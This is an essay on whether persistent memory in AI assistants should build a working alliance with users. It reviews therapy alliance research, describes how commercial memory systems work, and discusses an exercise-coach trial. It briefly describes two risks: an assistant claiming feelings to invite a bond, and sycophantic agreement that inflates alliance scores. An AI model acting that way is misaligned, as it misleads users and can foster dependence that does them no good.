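# Whether persistent memory in AI assistants should build or limit alliance with users

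## Working alliance, dependence and how assistants remember

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text they receive. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. In 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began adding persistent memory, which keeps information about a user from one conversation and uses it in later ones. Its main competitors have since done the same. OpenAI's *Una base més sòlida per a la memòria de ChatGPT* (2026), the Catalan version of a June announcement, puts the scale at hundreds of millions of users and time spans of several years.

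People bring insomnia, grief and family quarrels to AI assistants, as well as spreadsheets. For people with such personal troubles, an assistant that remembers begins to resemble a helper they return to, such as a counsellor or tutor. Psychologists have studied such helpers for decades, and they call the collaboration between a helper and the person helped the working alliance. In psychotherapy, a good alliance is associated with better results. That doesn't mean a program should try to form one, because users may also come to depend on the program in ways that do them no good. Designers have to decide whether an assistant's memory should build or limit an alliance with the user, and that decision depends a good deal on what an alliance is.

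### Bordin's account of the alliance

Most later work on the working alliance starts from Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. The idea came from psychoanalysis, where some writers had stressed the contract between analyst and patient and others the real human relationship between them. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, combined these two views and restated the result to fit any therapy. In his account, an alliance has three parts: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and a bond.

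Goals are what the two people are trying to change. A psychoanalyst and a patient agree to examine the patient's whole way of thinking and feeling, while a behaviour therapist and a patient may agree to change just one habit. Agreement matters because people arrive with different needs. In Bordin's example, someone who is short of food has little use for a goal that concerns only his inner life.

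Tasks are what each person does to reach the goals. The patient might say whatever comes to mind, or keep a daily tally of the times he stood up for himself. The therapist might interpret, or mostly listen. Bordin was convinced that a task helps only as far as the therapist can vividly connect it to the patient's own sense of the difficulty. Horvath and Marx, writing on counselling, add that both people must see the tasks as relevant and effective, and each must accept responsibility for doing them.

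The bond consists of trust, liking and feeling understood. Bordin thought that bonds differ in kind as well as in strength. A therapist who gives a patient a form for recording assertive acts forms a different kind of bond from one who talks about his or her own feelings, but not necessarily a weaker or stronger one. Some therapists act more as caretakers and some more as consultants. Liking each other also matters more to two people who will meet three times a week for years than to two who will part within three months. An assistant without memory is at the short extreme, because it meets the user for the first and last time in every conversation. Persistent memory moves it towards the long end, whether or not its designers intended it to form a relationship.

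Bordin meant the alliance to apply beyond therapy. He defined it as something between any person who seeks change and any "change agent", and named teacher and student as another case, though he had human beings in mind for both roles. He also proposed that the strength of the alliance may matter more than the therapist's method, but conceded in 1979 that there was little direct evidence for this. There is much more evidence now. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy.

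The standard way for such studies to measure the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), a questionnaire that Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg built on Bordin's three parts. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital that catalogues clinical measures, the full form has 36 statements, twelve for each part. The client rates each statement from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"), which gives 12 to 84 points per part and 36 to 252 in all. Therapists and outside observers have their own versions. In paraphrase, one goal statement is that the client and therapist are working towards goals they both agreed on. One task statement is that what the client does in therapy gives them new ways of looking at their problem, and one bond statement is that the client believes the therapist likes them. The bond statement is odd when applied to a chatbot, because a user can sincerely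 choose "always" and the score will reflect that belief whether or not the software likes them.

The WAI also has shorter forms, including a revised twelve-item version, the WAI-SR. CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory*, a guide from a network of university counselling centres, describes a six-item version and gives no universal cutoff scores; clinicians watch how a client's scores change over time. A single WAI score for an assistant therefore means little without a comparison. Several studies have found that goal and task scores are closely correlated, and some researchers merge the two. In practice, the clearest distinction is between the bond and agreement about the work.

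### Attachment, reliance and dependence

The therapy literature does not fully separate the alliance from attachment in the everyday sense of a close tie. Castonguay, Constantino and Grosse Holtforth (2006) repeat a definition of the alliance as the collaborative part of the relationship, "in the context of an affective bond or positive attachment". A narrower sense of attachment is more useful here, that of an emotional tie to a particular person or thing, which shows in seeking it out and in distress at losing it. A man with a bad knee who agrees with his physiotherapist to climb stairs by spring, does the exercises and trusts her advice has a good working alliance, but he may not feel much when she moves to another clinic. A customer who has never worked with her barber on anything except her hair is still attached to him if she is sad for weeks when he retires after twenty years of cutting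 it.

Reliance means making use of someone or something. A shopkeeper who has an accountant do her tax return every year relies on him, which is sensible because the return is correct and she has time for the shop. Dependence is reliance that persists or grows although it brings no benefit, does harm, or crowds out a person's own abilities or other people. For example, a man might phone the same friend before every small purchase, although the friend knows no more about the products than he does. His choices don't improve, and after a year he can hardly make a small purchase alone.

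To call something dependence, one has to know what the help achieves and what it displaces, and a conversation log seldom contains either. The frequency of requests is not enough to identify dependence, since a diabetic who checks a glucose meter eight times a day relies on it well. Nor is strength of feeling, since the man with the kettles need not be especially fond of his friend.

Bordin expected the link between alliance and dependency to be complicated. He was convinced that the bond would matter from the start for an openly dependent person. For someone who resists depending on others, he thought the bond might get in the way at first and become necessary later. This was a clinician's judgement with little data to support it, but if it is roughly right, an assistant with one fixed level of warmth will not suit every user.

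### How memory works

A language model computes each reply from the text in its context, which holds the company's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software adds. Memory usually leaves the model unchanged. The software saves information during or after one conversation and adds it to the context of a later one. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into extraction, retrieval and formatting, with some kind of store in between.

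In the extraction step, a language model reads the conversation and picks out short statements about the user. The three commercial systems that Bensal and colleagues tested store these statements differently. Mem0 keeps snippets of plain text and consolidates them, Zep keeps a graph of linked facts, and MemOS attaches further details to each memory, such as the period for which it holds. When the user returns, the retrieval step selects which memories to use. MemOS and Zep searched their stores for entries relevant to the new question, while Mem0, as the researchers ran it, returned everything it held for that user. In the final step, insertion, the researchers placed the retrieved memories in a bulleted list before the question, and the model read the list with the rest of its input.

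Very little of a conversation's text reaches the model this way. In one set of tests, the earlier conversations had up to four turns on each side, and Mem0 retrieved an average of 1.3 memories, about 47 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). MemOS retrieved 2.5 memories and Zep 3.8. The model cannot use anything the extraction step drops unless the software can also search the old conversations. David Gaertner (2026), an essayist on AI and literature, makes a related complaint in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, arguing that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

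The main assistants combine these forms in different ways. ChatGPT's newer memory is a continually updated summary that can draw on past chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes an older list of separate memories, which some users can switch back to. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve the answer. Anthropic's Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and on paid plans it can also search old conversations, according to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Until recently it summarised conversations after they ended; Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the change in August 2026. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists a memory summary, instructions the user has saved, and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from past chats.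 Microsoft's Copilot keeps key details such as a name, interests and goals, according to Microsoft's privacy FAQ.

For most people who use these products privately, memory is on by default, and all four companies let users turn it off. Anthropic has it on by default for every personal plan, and for members of most organisations that joined from 31 October 2026. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* gives the same default for British users, and Popular Science reports it for ChatGPT. However, when OpenAI extended its newer memory to free accounts, users in nearly all of Europe had to opt in, according to TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session*. That exception may no longer apply. In the workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot, the control that permits memory is on by default. A forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable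 Copilot Personalization and Memory*, also gives "on" as the default for the consumer version, but this is weaker evidence.

The products differ more in how they handle sensitive facts. Claude does not store information about health, religion or politics unless the user chooses to include it, though it stores information about the people in the user's life. Copilot leaves out sensitive data. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if a user shares it, and Google says Gemini may use such information from past chats to personalise answers.

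### A tenth conversation about sleep

Suppose a woman returns to an AI assistant for the tenth time to say that she slept badly and that her sister is still not answering her messages.

Without memory, the assistant has only the company's instructions and her one sentence. It can sensibly ask how long she has been sleeping badly and what the quarrel was about, and suggest a regular bedtime and less coffee. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the assistant has no record that she has already answered those questions on nine earlier evenings.

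With memory, the model's input includes a few lines about her above her sentence. She has woken at about three most nights since September. She gave up evening coffee, but it made no difference. She started a sleep diary and stopped after four days. She and her sister fell out over who should look after their father, and she has written her sister a letter but not sent it. The model can now skip the advice about coffee and ask why she stopped the diary, suggest a doctor after so many weeks, or ask about the letter. It could also use the same lines to write that it has been thinking of her since last time and is glad she came back. Researchers use the term relationship-seeking behaviour for conduct like this, which invites a social bond through claimed feelings or signs of personal investment.

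The notes contain her account of the quarrel but not her sister's. Unless the software also keeps dates or a count, they do not show that this is the tenth visit, which a careful friend would notice. What the assistant remembers also depends on the product. With Claude's default settings, memory would probably include the quarrel but not the bad sleep, which is a health matter, so the assistant might ask about her sister and then suggest giving up coffee.

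In Bordin's terms, the diary and the letter are tasks, and her goals are to sleep through the night and to be on speaking terms with her sister. Memory can support this work by keeping track of it, support the bond by making her feel known, or do both at once. OpenAI's description of good memory focuses more on the work. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes, but it does not list making the user feel understood as an aim. By contrast, Gaertner finds that the industry's advertising often presents memory as "being known".

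There is some reason to think that the work and the bond in an alliance can fail separately. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a study of 221 client records from a training clinic, found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakening bond to lead to a rupture, meaning a strain or breakdown in the alliance. The records come from one clinic and concern human therapists, so they can only suggest what might happen with software. The opposite failure, a warm bond with no work going on, is easy to picture in the woman's case: she feels better after each conversation, leaves the diary shut, and comes back for an eleventh evening. Bordin noticed something similar in prisons, where staff and inmates tend to reach an understanding whose only purpose is to get through their time together with as little upset as possible.

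He also argued that the more a task touches what people normally protect, the more trust and attachment it requires, which is a reason to doubt that a designer can keep the work and leave out the bond. A reminder about a sleep diary requires hardly any. But the woman might never mention the unsent letter to an assistant she does not trust. If she trusts the assistant and can talk the letter over with it every night, she may feel less need to send it.

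## Does a good alliance make therapy work?

Patients who have a good alliance with their therapist tend to finish therapy in better health than patients who don't. Researchers have confirmed this so often that hardly anyone disputes it, but they still disagree about the reason. A good alliance may help people recover, or people who are already recovering may come to like their therapist more and see more sense in the treatment. Designers of an AI assistant would have little reason to copy the alliance if it only accompanies recovery.

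### What a correlation of 0.28 means

The 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. It covered more than 30,000 patients in studies published between 1978 and 2017. Four earlier meta-analyses, the first from 1991, had found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28.

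The average correlation between alliance and outcome was almost the same for therapy by internet, email, video or telephone (0.275) as for therapy in person, although several researchers had expected the alliance to matter less when therapist and patient are not in the same room. It comes from only 23 samples and 1,178 clients. Most of the treatments were online courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. All of them are older than today's AI assistants.

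Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. The square of 0.278 is 0.077, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in how well patients do. The other 92% is associated with other factors, including how ill patients were, what happened to them outside therapy, and errors in the questionnaires.

The same number looks larger when expressed as a rate of improvement. If patients are split evenly into those with stronger and weaker alliances, and the better half of all outcomes counts as "improved", then about 59% of the stronger-alliance group will have improved, against 41% of the other group. This assumes that both scores follow the usual bell curve. A common shortcut, which treats alliance and outcome as yes-or-no matters, gives a larger difference, 64% against 36%. By either method, more than a third of patients with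 weaker alliances improve. These percentages compare different patients, so they don't predict what would happen to one patient if the therapist improved the alliance.

Flückiger and colleagues estimated that about 71% of the variation between the studies' results reflects true differences between the studies rather than chance. The correlation between alliance and outcome was only 0.14 for patients with substance use disorders and 0.15 for those with eating disorders, against 0.26 for those with depression. It did not differ significantly between types of therapy. Results may also vary because researchers measured alliance with 39 different questionnaires. Even the four best-established ones share less than half of their variance.

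The correlation between alliance and outcome also depended on when researchers measured the alliance. Ratings from the first five sessions correlated with outcome at 0.22, and ratings from the last few sessions at 0.30. This difference may not mean much, because two measurements taken close together usually agree better than two taken months apart. However, patients who rate the alliance near the end of therapy also already know whether it has worked, which may affect their ratings.

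### Patients who would have done well anyway

Differences between patients could produce a correlation between alliance and recovery even if the alliance had no effect. For example, people with mild depression and a hopeful temperament might like their therapists and also recover quickly. Researchers usually address this by measuring such characteristics at intake and adjusting for them statistically. In the 2018 meta-analysis, 66 studies gave the correlation both with and without this kind of adjustment. It fell from 0.25 to 0.22 after adjustment, and the difference was not significant.

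*Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) examined the same problem in 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Some of the original studies had adjusted for patients' characteristics at intake, some for aspects of the treatment, such as how competent the therapist was or how closely they followed the method, and some for both. The average correlations between alliance and outcome ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 with or without the adjustments.

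This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it can't answer every form, because an adjustment only covers what researchers measured. If the intake form has no question about hopefulness, the adjustment can't remove the effect of hopefulness from the correlation.

Comparing therapists can also help show whether a good alliance causes recovery. Suppose Dr Adams's patients report better alliances on average than Dr Baker's, and also recover more often. One unusually amiable patient could hardly explain that. But if the link appears only among Dr Adams's own patients, with the friendlier ones doing better, the patients' dispositions may fully explain it. *Untangling the alliance outcome correlation* separates these two kinds of variation. According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, which cites a later meta-analysis, differences between therapists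 influence outcomes more than differences among one therapist's patients.

*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested this indirectly with 152 studies. The researchers divided the number of patients in each study by the number of therapists. Differences in alliance come only from the patients when one therapist treats everyone, but they also come from the therapists when each patient has a different one. The ratio affected the size of the correlation between alliance and outcome, even after the researchers controlled for who rated the alliance, the questionnaire, the study design and whether the patients had personality disorders.

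The evidence is mixed. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that therapists whose young clients generally reported strong alliances did not get better results, but that an alliance that was strong for a particular client predicted a good outcome for that client. In a trial with chronic fatigue patients, *Therapist Effects and the Impact of Early Therapeutic Alliance on Symptomatic Outcome* found no effect of either the alliance or the therapist on fatigue or physical functioning, although the trial was large enough to detect a moderate effect.

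Even where therapists differ, the ones who form good alliances may also be better at choosing an exercise or noticing that a patient has stopped sleeping. Comparing therapists is also of limited use for software. Everyone who uses the same version of an assistant has, in effect, the same therapist, so differences between therapists cannot explain why one user benefits more than another. Those differences are more relevant to a company choosing between two designs.

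### The same patient from one session to the next

A within-patient analysis avoids comparing people with each other. It splits every alliance score into two parts:

score in a session = the patient's average + that session's deviation from the average

If one patient rates the alliance at 5, 6, 4 and 7 over four sessions and another rates it at 2, 3, 1 and 4, their averages are 5.5 and 2.5, but both have the same deviations from those averages, which are −0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +1.5. The analysis ignores the averages and tests whether a patient's symptoms are lower than usual after a session with a better alliance than usual. A patient's schooling and childhood don't change between sessions, so they can't account for the result.

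Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this with the original data of 17 studies from nine countries, which together had 5,350 participants. They looked at the first seven sessions and fitted the same model to every data set. In simplified form it reads:

next symptoms = β₀ + β₁ × alliance now + β₂ × symptoms now + remainder

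Alliance and symptoms are expressed here as deviations, in units of the patient's own standard deviation. The second term on the right is the one of interest. The third controls for the patient's earlier symptoms, so that a continuing bad spell isn't mistaken for an effect of the alliance.

The estimate of β₁ was −0.065, with a confidence interval from −0.092 to −0.038. After a session in which the alliance was one standard deviation better than usual, symptoms at the next session were about a fifteenth of a standard deviation lower. The researchers also tested whether symptoms predicted the alliance. When a patient arrived with more symptoms than usual, the alliance was worse after that session, with a coefficient of −0.148. Alliance and symptoms therefore seem to affect each other, and the researchers describe an upward spiral in which improvement in one leads to improvement in the other.

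The timing of the ratings may explain part of why symptoms appeared to affect the alliance more than twice as strongly as the alliance affected symptoms. Patients usually rated their symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it, so the effect of symptoms was measured over about 50 minutes and the effect of the alliance over a week. One study of therapy for panic disorder suggests that a week is a long time for this purpose, because the alliance rose during each session and fell again before the next.

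The weekly effect is small. It might still add up over months if it carried forward, but a better alliance in one session only weakly predicted a better alliance in the next (0.044, just short of significance). With about five sessions per patient, this sort of analysis tends to understate such carry-over. The link between a good session and later relief was also weaker in patients with many symptoms, who most needed it, and stronger in those whose alliance was good in general.

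Stable traits therefore can't explain the link, but events in a patient's life still could. A patient who makes up with her husband on Monday may enjoy Tuesday's session more and feel better the week after, and her improvement would be wrongly attributed to the session. The same person also filled in both questionnaires, so an optimistic mood could affect both sets of answers.

### When improvement comes first

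The sceptical view is that the alliance is largely a by-product of getting better. Early support came from small studies that controlled for improvement made before the alliance was measured. Klein (2003) lists three, with 25, 32 and 54 depressed patients, in which the alliance did not significantly predict later change. Studies this small would miss a correlation of 0.22 more often than not. Several larger ones, including Klein's, did find that the alliance predicts later improvement. But the link is generally weaker in such studies than in the meta-analyses that don't separate earlier from later change.

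Some of the questionnaires add to the problem because they ask about progress as well as the relationship. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* used one such questionnaire with depressed outpatients in cognitive behavioural therapy and analysed its two halves separately. The more patients had already improved, the more helpful they rated the therapy. Scores for collaboration, which is closer to what Bordin meant by alliance, were related to neither earlier nor later improvement. If therapy is helping a patient and she says so, her answer will correlate with her recovery, but it would be odd to call her answer a cause.

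Early improvement also predicts the final result better than the alliance does. In their session-by-session analysis, Flückiger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that compared patients who responded early with those who did not, and found a correlation of 0.40 between early response and outcome. If early improvement both raised the alliance and led to a good result, while the alliance itself had no effect on the result, the correlation between alliance and outcome would be the product of the other two correlations. To produce the 0.22 seen with early alliance ratings, early improvement would have to correlate with the alliance at 0.55, since 0.55 times 0.40 is 0.22.

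That figure is high for two questionnaires that are supposed to measure different things. Some of the adjusted correlations in the 2018 meta-analysis also controlled for early symptom change, and they hardly fell. Early improvement can probably explain part of the link, and more of it when the questionnaire asks about progress or patients complete it late, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

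### Attempts to change the relationship

In principle, researchers could settle the question by assigning some patients to a good alliance and others to a bad one, then comparing the results. Flückiger and colleagues consider this impossible in psychotherapy, partly on ethical grounds and partly because two people create an alliance together, so researchers can't impose it on them.

Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, found a partial solution to this problem. They reanalysed a trial that randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis to routine care alone, routine care plus cognitive behavioural therapy, or routine care plus supportive counselling. Both therapies reduced symptoms at 18 months by about the same amount. Patients in therapy rated the alliance in the fourth session on a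 scale from 0 to 7.

The reanalysis used instrumental variables, a method that can use the random assignment of treatment to estimate the effect of something that wasn't assigned, such as the alliance. Suppose that patients with more schooling form better alliances in therapy. The trial randomly assigned both these patients and those with less schooling to therapy or only routine care. If therapy has a bigger advantage over routine care among the better educated, the model attributes the extra advantage to the alliance and the number of sessions. A hidden tendency to get well can't distort the comparison, because random assignment spreads that tendency across the groups. Besides schooling, the reanalysis used patients' initial symptoms, how long they had gone untreated, and their treatment centre.

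Each additional session lowered the symptom score at 18 months by about 3 points when the alliance was the best possible, but raised it by nearly 8 when the alliance was the worst possible. The model assumes the effect changes linearly between these extremes, so further sessions help only when the patient rates the alliance above roughly 5 out of 7.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that the alliance causes improvement in psychotherapy, because it deals with unmeasured causes and the session-by-session results agree with it. Goldsmith and colleagues call it the first demonstration of its kind. But alliance scores were missing for 45% of the patients in therapy, and the harm from a bad alliance could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points per session. The method also assumes that schooling and the other characteristics make therapy work better only through sessions and alliance, though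 schooling might well make the written exercises easier too.

Medicine offers more direct experiments, since a doctor can follow a script. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) recruited 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbs digestion. Participants could keep taking their usual medicines for it if they didn't change the regimen. One group stayed on a waiting list, and two groups received sham acupuncture with needles that retract into their handles. The acupuncturists told one of the sham groups that they had been instructed not to converse with patients. With the other, they were warm, listened actively, asked what the patient thought had caused the illness, and expressed confidence that acupuncture would prove valuable.

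| After three weeks | Waiting list | Sham needles, little contact | Sham needles, warm and confident practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of first visit | none | under 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Patients with adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (scale of 0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

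The practitioner's manner raised the share of patients with adequate relief by 18 percentage points, slightly more than the gain from the needles over the waiting list. Only the third group's severity scores fell on average by more than 50 points, which is a reliable sign of improvement in this illness. The difference was still there after six weeks.

However, the trial didn't test the alliance alone. The warm practitioners also spent at least 40 minutes longer on the first visit and promised success. Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019), in *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, distinguish a patient's sense that the doctor is competent from the sense that the doctor is warm, and note that the third group's script raised both. By the sixth week, 84% of that group believed their needles were real, compared with 56% of the group with little contact. Patients reported all the outcomes themselves.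 The trial shows that the way a helper treats people can change how they feel within weeks, but it doesn't show which part of the helper's behaviour was responsible or whether anything changed in the gut.

John Kelley, who had worked on the acupuncture trial, later led a review with stricter criteria, *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014). It included only trials in which visits were the same length for all patients, which would have ruled out the acupuncture trial, and it excluded mental health care. In most of the thirteen remaining trials, physicians had learned to communicate better with patients who had conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or osteoarthritis.

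A better relationship between doctor and patient had an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but small. The correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in therapy is equivalent to about 0.58 standard deviations, five times as much. Part of the gap exists because a doctor's kindness affects blood pressure less than mood. Kelley and colleagues note that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is smaller still, at 0.06. But eight of the thirteen trials also added something else, such as leaflets or feedback on the patient's condition, so the relationship may not account for all of the 0.11.

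Back pain treatment falls somewhere between the two fields, because patients have to do exercises and report their own pain. The review *Impact of contextual factors on patient outcomes* found three controlled trials, totalling 413 patients, in which deliberately strengthening the alliance was associated with better results. A fourth trial found no difference. Its researchers suggested that they might have failed to improve the alliance, or that all the patients had got on well with their practitioner from the first meeting.

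The obvious way to test whether a good alliance makes psychotherapy work is to train some therapists in forming alliances and compare their patients with those of other therapists. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* describes a pilot trial of an eight-week course in which therapists practised these skills and gave each other feedback. The researchers asked patients about the alliance but did not track their symptoms, which they acknowledge as a major limitation. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a larger randomised trial at several centres, in which therapists learn to deal with strains in the alliance while treating depression. This trial comes closer to the experiment the field needs because it aims to prevent bad outcomes as well as low alliance scores.

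### Agreement or bond

If the alliance does help, a designer will want to know which part of it helps. Much of this research concerns depression. *Two Aspects of the Therapeutic Alliance* (Webb, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2011) found that, among patients in cognitive therapy, agreement on goals and tasks predicted later improvement, while the bond between patient and therapist did not.

An online programme for people with mild to moderate depressive symptoms gave a similar result. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* reports that, among participants who had a guide, early alliance scores correlated with the change in symptoms at 0.27 for tasks, 0.15 for goals and 0.00 for the bond. Task and goal scores were more closely correlated with each other (0.78) than with the bond (0.31 for tasks and 0.43 for goals), which supports treating agreement and bond as separate.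 Among participants without a guide, the correlations with symptom change were similar, at 0.22 for tasks, 0.25 for goals and 0.19 for the bond.

Within-patient research also offers some support. Flückiger and colleagues report that Hoffart and colleagues found in 2013 this kind of session-by-session link for the task part of the alliance in patients with post-traumatic stress. But in the study of depressed outpatients, collaboration scores predicted nothing.

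Most of this evidence comes from cognitive and behavioural treatments, which set homework. When a patient is supposed to keep a diary or enter a crowded shop every day, his opinion of these tasks presumably matters. Bordin expected each kind of therapy to need its own mixture of goals, tasks and bond, and a treatment that consists mainly of talking about painful memories may depend more on trust. The acupuncture trial, in which patients only had to lie still, suggests that warmth matters too, at least when combined with confidence and time.

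On balance, agreement about the work has somewhat better support than the bond as a predictor of recovery from depression, but there are few studies and the differences they found are small. None of them shows that therapy would keep its benefit without the bond, and Bordin's view that sensitive tasks require trust is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Ruptures

A good alliance can include disagreement. The 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues includes part of a fifth session with a man in therapy for constant worry. He says the therapist is the expert and should just tell him what to do. The therapist thanks him for his trust but insists that they need a common understanding, and brings up the diary of thoughts they had agreed on. The man calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks what exactly is silly about it, rather than dropping the diary or defending it. The man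 gradually reveals that he is afraid of what an honest look at himself might do to his marriage, and unsure whether his wife should see what he writes.

Researchers would call a worse version of this moment a rupture. Ruptures are common, and in the session-by-session study, Flückiger and colleagues cite growing evidence that patients do worse when ruptures go unresolved. The usual advice is to address a rupture directly and at once. The evidence for repair has the same weakness as the evidence for the alliance in general, because patients who make up with their therapist may have milder problems or better social skills than those who don't.

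Ruptures are also easy to miss. Some patients who describe themselves as too friendly may rate the therapist highly out of politeness and not mention what bothered them. A high alliance score can therefore mean that the alliance is good or that the patient is reluctant to complain.

### Dependence on therapists

We can learn much less about dependence from alliance research. The studies described above measured symptoms, relief, quality of life and whether patients stayed in treatment. A woman whose depression has lifted, but who can't make a decision without asking her therapist first, would count as a success on all of these measures.

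Staying in treatment is a particularly awkward measure of success. Researchers usually count dropping out as a bad result, which makes sense when a treatment works and has a fixed length. In the session-by-session data, patients with better early alliances were less likely to leave. But a patient may also stay because leaving has become too hard, and researchers would still count her as a good outcome. In the psychosis trial, more sessions appeared to do harm when the alliance was poor.

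That trial also contains some reassuring evidence that the benefits of therapy can last without weekly sessions. Patients in therapy had one session a week for six weeks and then two booster sessions. They were still better off 18 months after the start than patients who had not received therapy. However, this result doesn't show whether any of them missed their therapist or found it harder to cope alone.

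### Conditions that an assistant may lack

All these findings come from settings with features that go unmentioned because every therapy has them, such as a trained helper. The acupuncturists in Kaptchuk's trial were licensed, and they still needed 20 hours of instruction to deliver two kinds of conversation reliably. Raters who watched a sample of the videotaped sessions found that 97% followed the script. In the psychosis trial, expert practitioners supervised the therapists. An assistant may have been trained on a great deal of text about therapy, but there is little reason to expect the same results from it unless its maker makes comparable checks on how it behaves with one person over weeks.

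Therapy also begins with a goal. A patient comes because of a problem such as panic attacks or drinking, and spends the first sessions deciding with the therapist what to work on. But a person may open an assistant to convert a recipe, mention a divorce in passing, and return to the divorce every evening for a month without either side saying what the conversations are for. Memory can't supply a goal that the user has never considered, though it can record one that the user has stated.

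Flückiger and colleagues stress that agreeing on goals and tasks does not mean the therapist accepts whatever the patient proposes, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation. The worried man's therapist could have earned a higher score that afternoon by letting him off the diary. Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant might score very well for agreement on the Working Alliance Inventory, but those scores would not mean what they do in therapy, where the therapist is free to object.

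The last condition is that therapy ends. Patients in the psychosis trial could expect eight sessions, and even in open-ended therapy people usually have to manage by themselves for a week between appointments. The end gives therapist and patient a reason to ask whether the treatment is working and what the patient can now do alone. An assistant with persistent memory is available at any hour and has no final session unless someone designs one.

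## Trials of therapy, coaching and companion chatbots

People report an alliance with software, and did so well before today's language models existed. It is harder to tell whether the alliance benefits them. Researchers have tested programs meant to encourage exercise, relieve depression, ease the distress of cancer or provide company. Several of these programs kept information about their users, but no trial compared a program that remembered with the same program without its memory, as a few other experiments have done. The trials therefore don't show whether memory itself helped or harmed anyone.

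### An exercise coach called Laura

*Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005) describes a month-long trial from 2002 with adults who wanted to exercise more. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of a program that set goals, charted progress and offered pages of advice. One group used only web forms. The second group also talked for a few minutes a day with Laura, an animated coach with scripted lines, and mostly picked their replies from menus. In the third group, Laura gave the same coaching but also made small talk, expressed sympathy, joked, used first names and mentioned how long it had been since the last conversation.

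Many of these additions depended on a database of what the user had told the program before. The plainer Laura also needed stored information to follow up on the previous day's exercise goals. Both versions therefore used memory to support the user's exercise, but only the friendlier one also used it to build a bond with the user.

| | Web forms only | Plainer Laura | Friendlier Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
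| Bond after 27 days (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Task agreement after 27 days (1 to 7) | – | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Goal agreement after 27 days (1 to 7) | – | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose a goodbye that included "I'll miss you" | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with 30 minutes of activity, end of program | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| The same, two weeks later | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

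The friendlier manner strengthened the bond slightly but significantly, and did not change agreement on goals and tasks. "I believe Laura likes me" was the only statement about the bond on which the two groups differed both after one week and after four weeks. Users of the friendlier version also had a stronger desire to keep working with Laura, but they did not exercise more.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because by the end of the month both Laura groups were active on more than six days out of seven, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a modest difference. Bickmore and colleagues thought that better agreement on goals and tasks would require a program that could negotiate them with the user. A language model is much better equipped to do this than a program that offers a menu of replies.

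In interviews, most of those who talked about motivation said they felt responsible to Laura for meeting their goals and guilty when they missed them. One user of the friendlier version found it harder to get motivated once nobody was checking. Three others from that group pleaded with the researchers to leave the program running. After the program stopped, activity fell in all three groups, including among people who had never used Laura, so the bond can't explain the decline. But the trial shows that people can miss a coach that hasn't taught them to stay active on their own.

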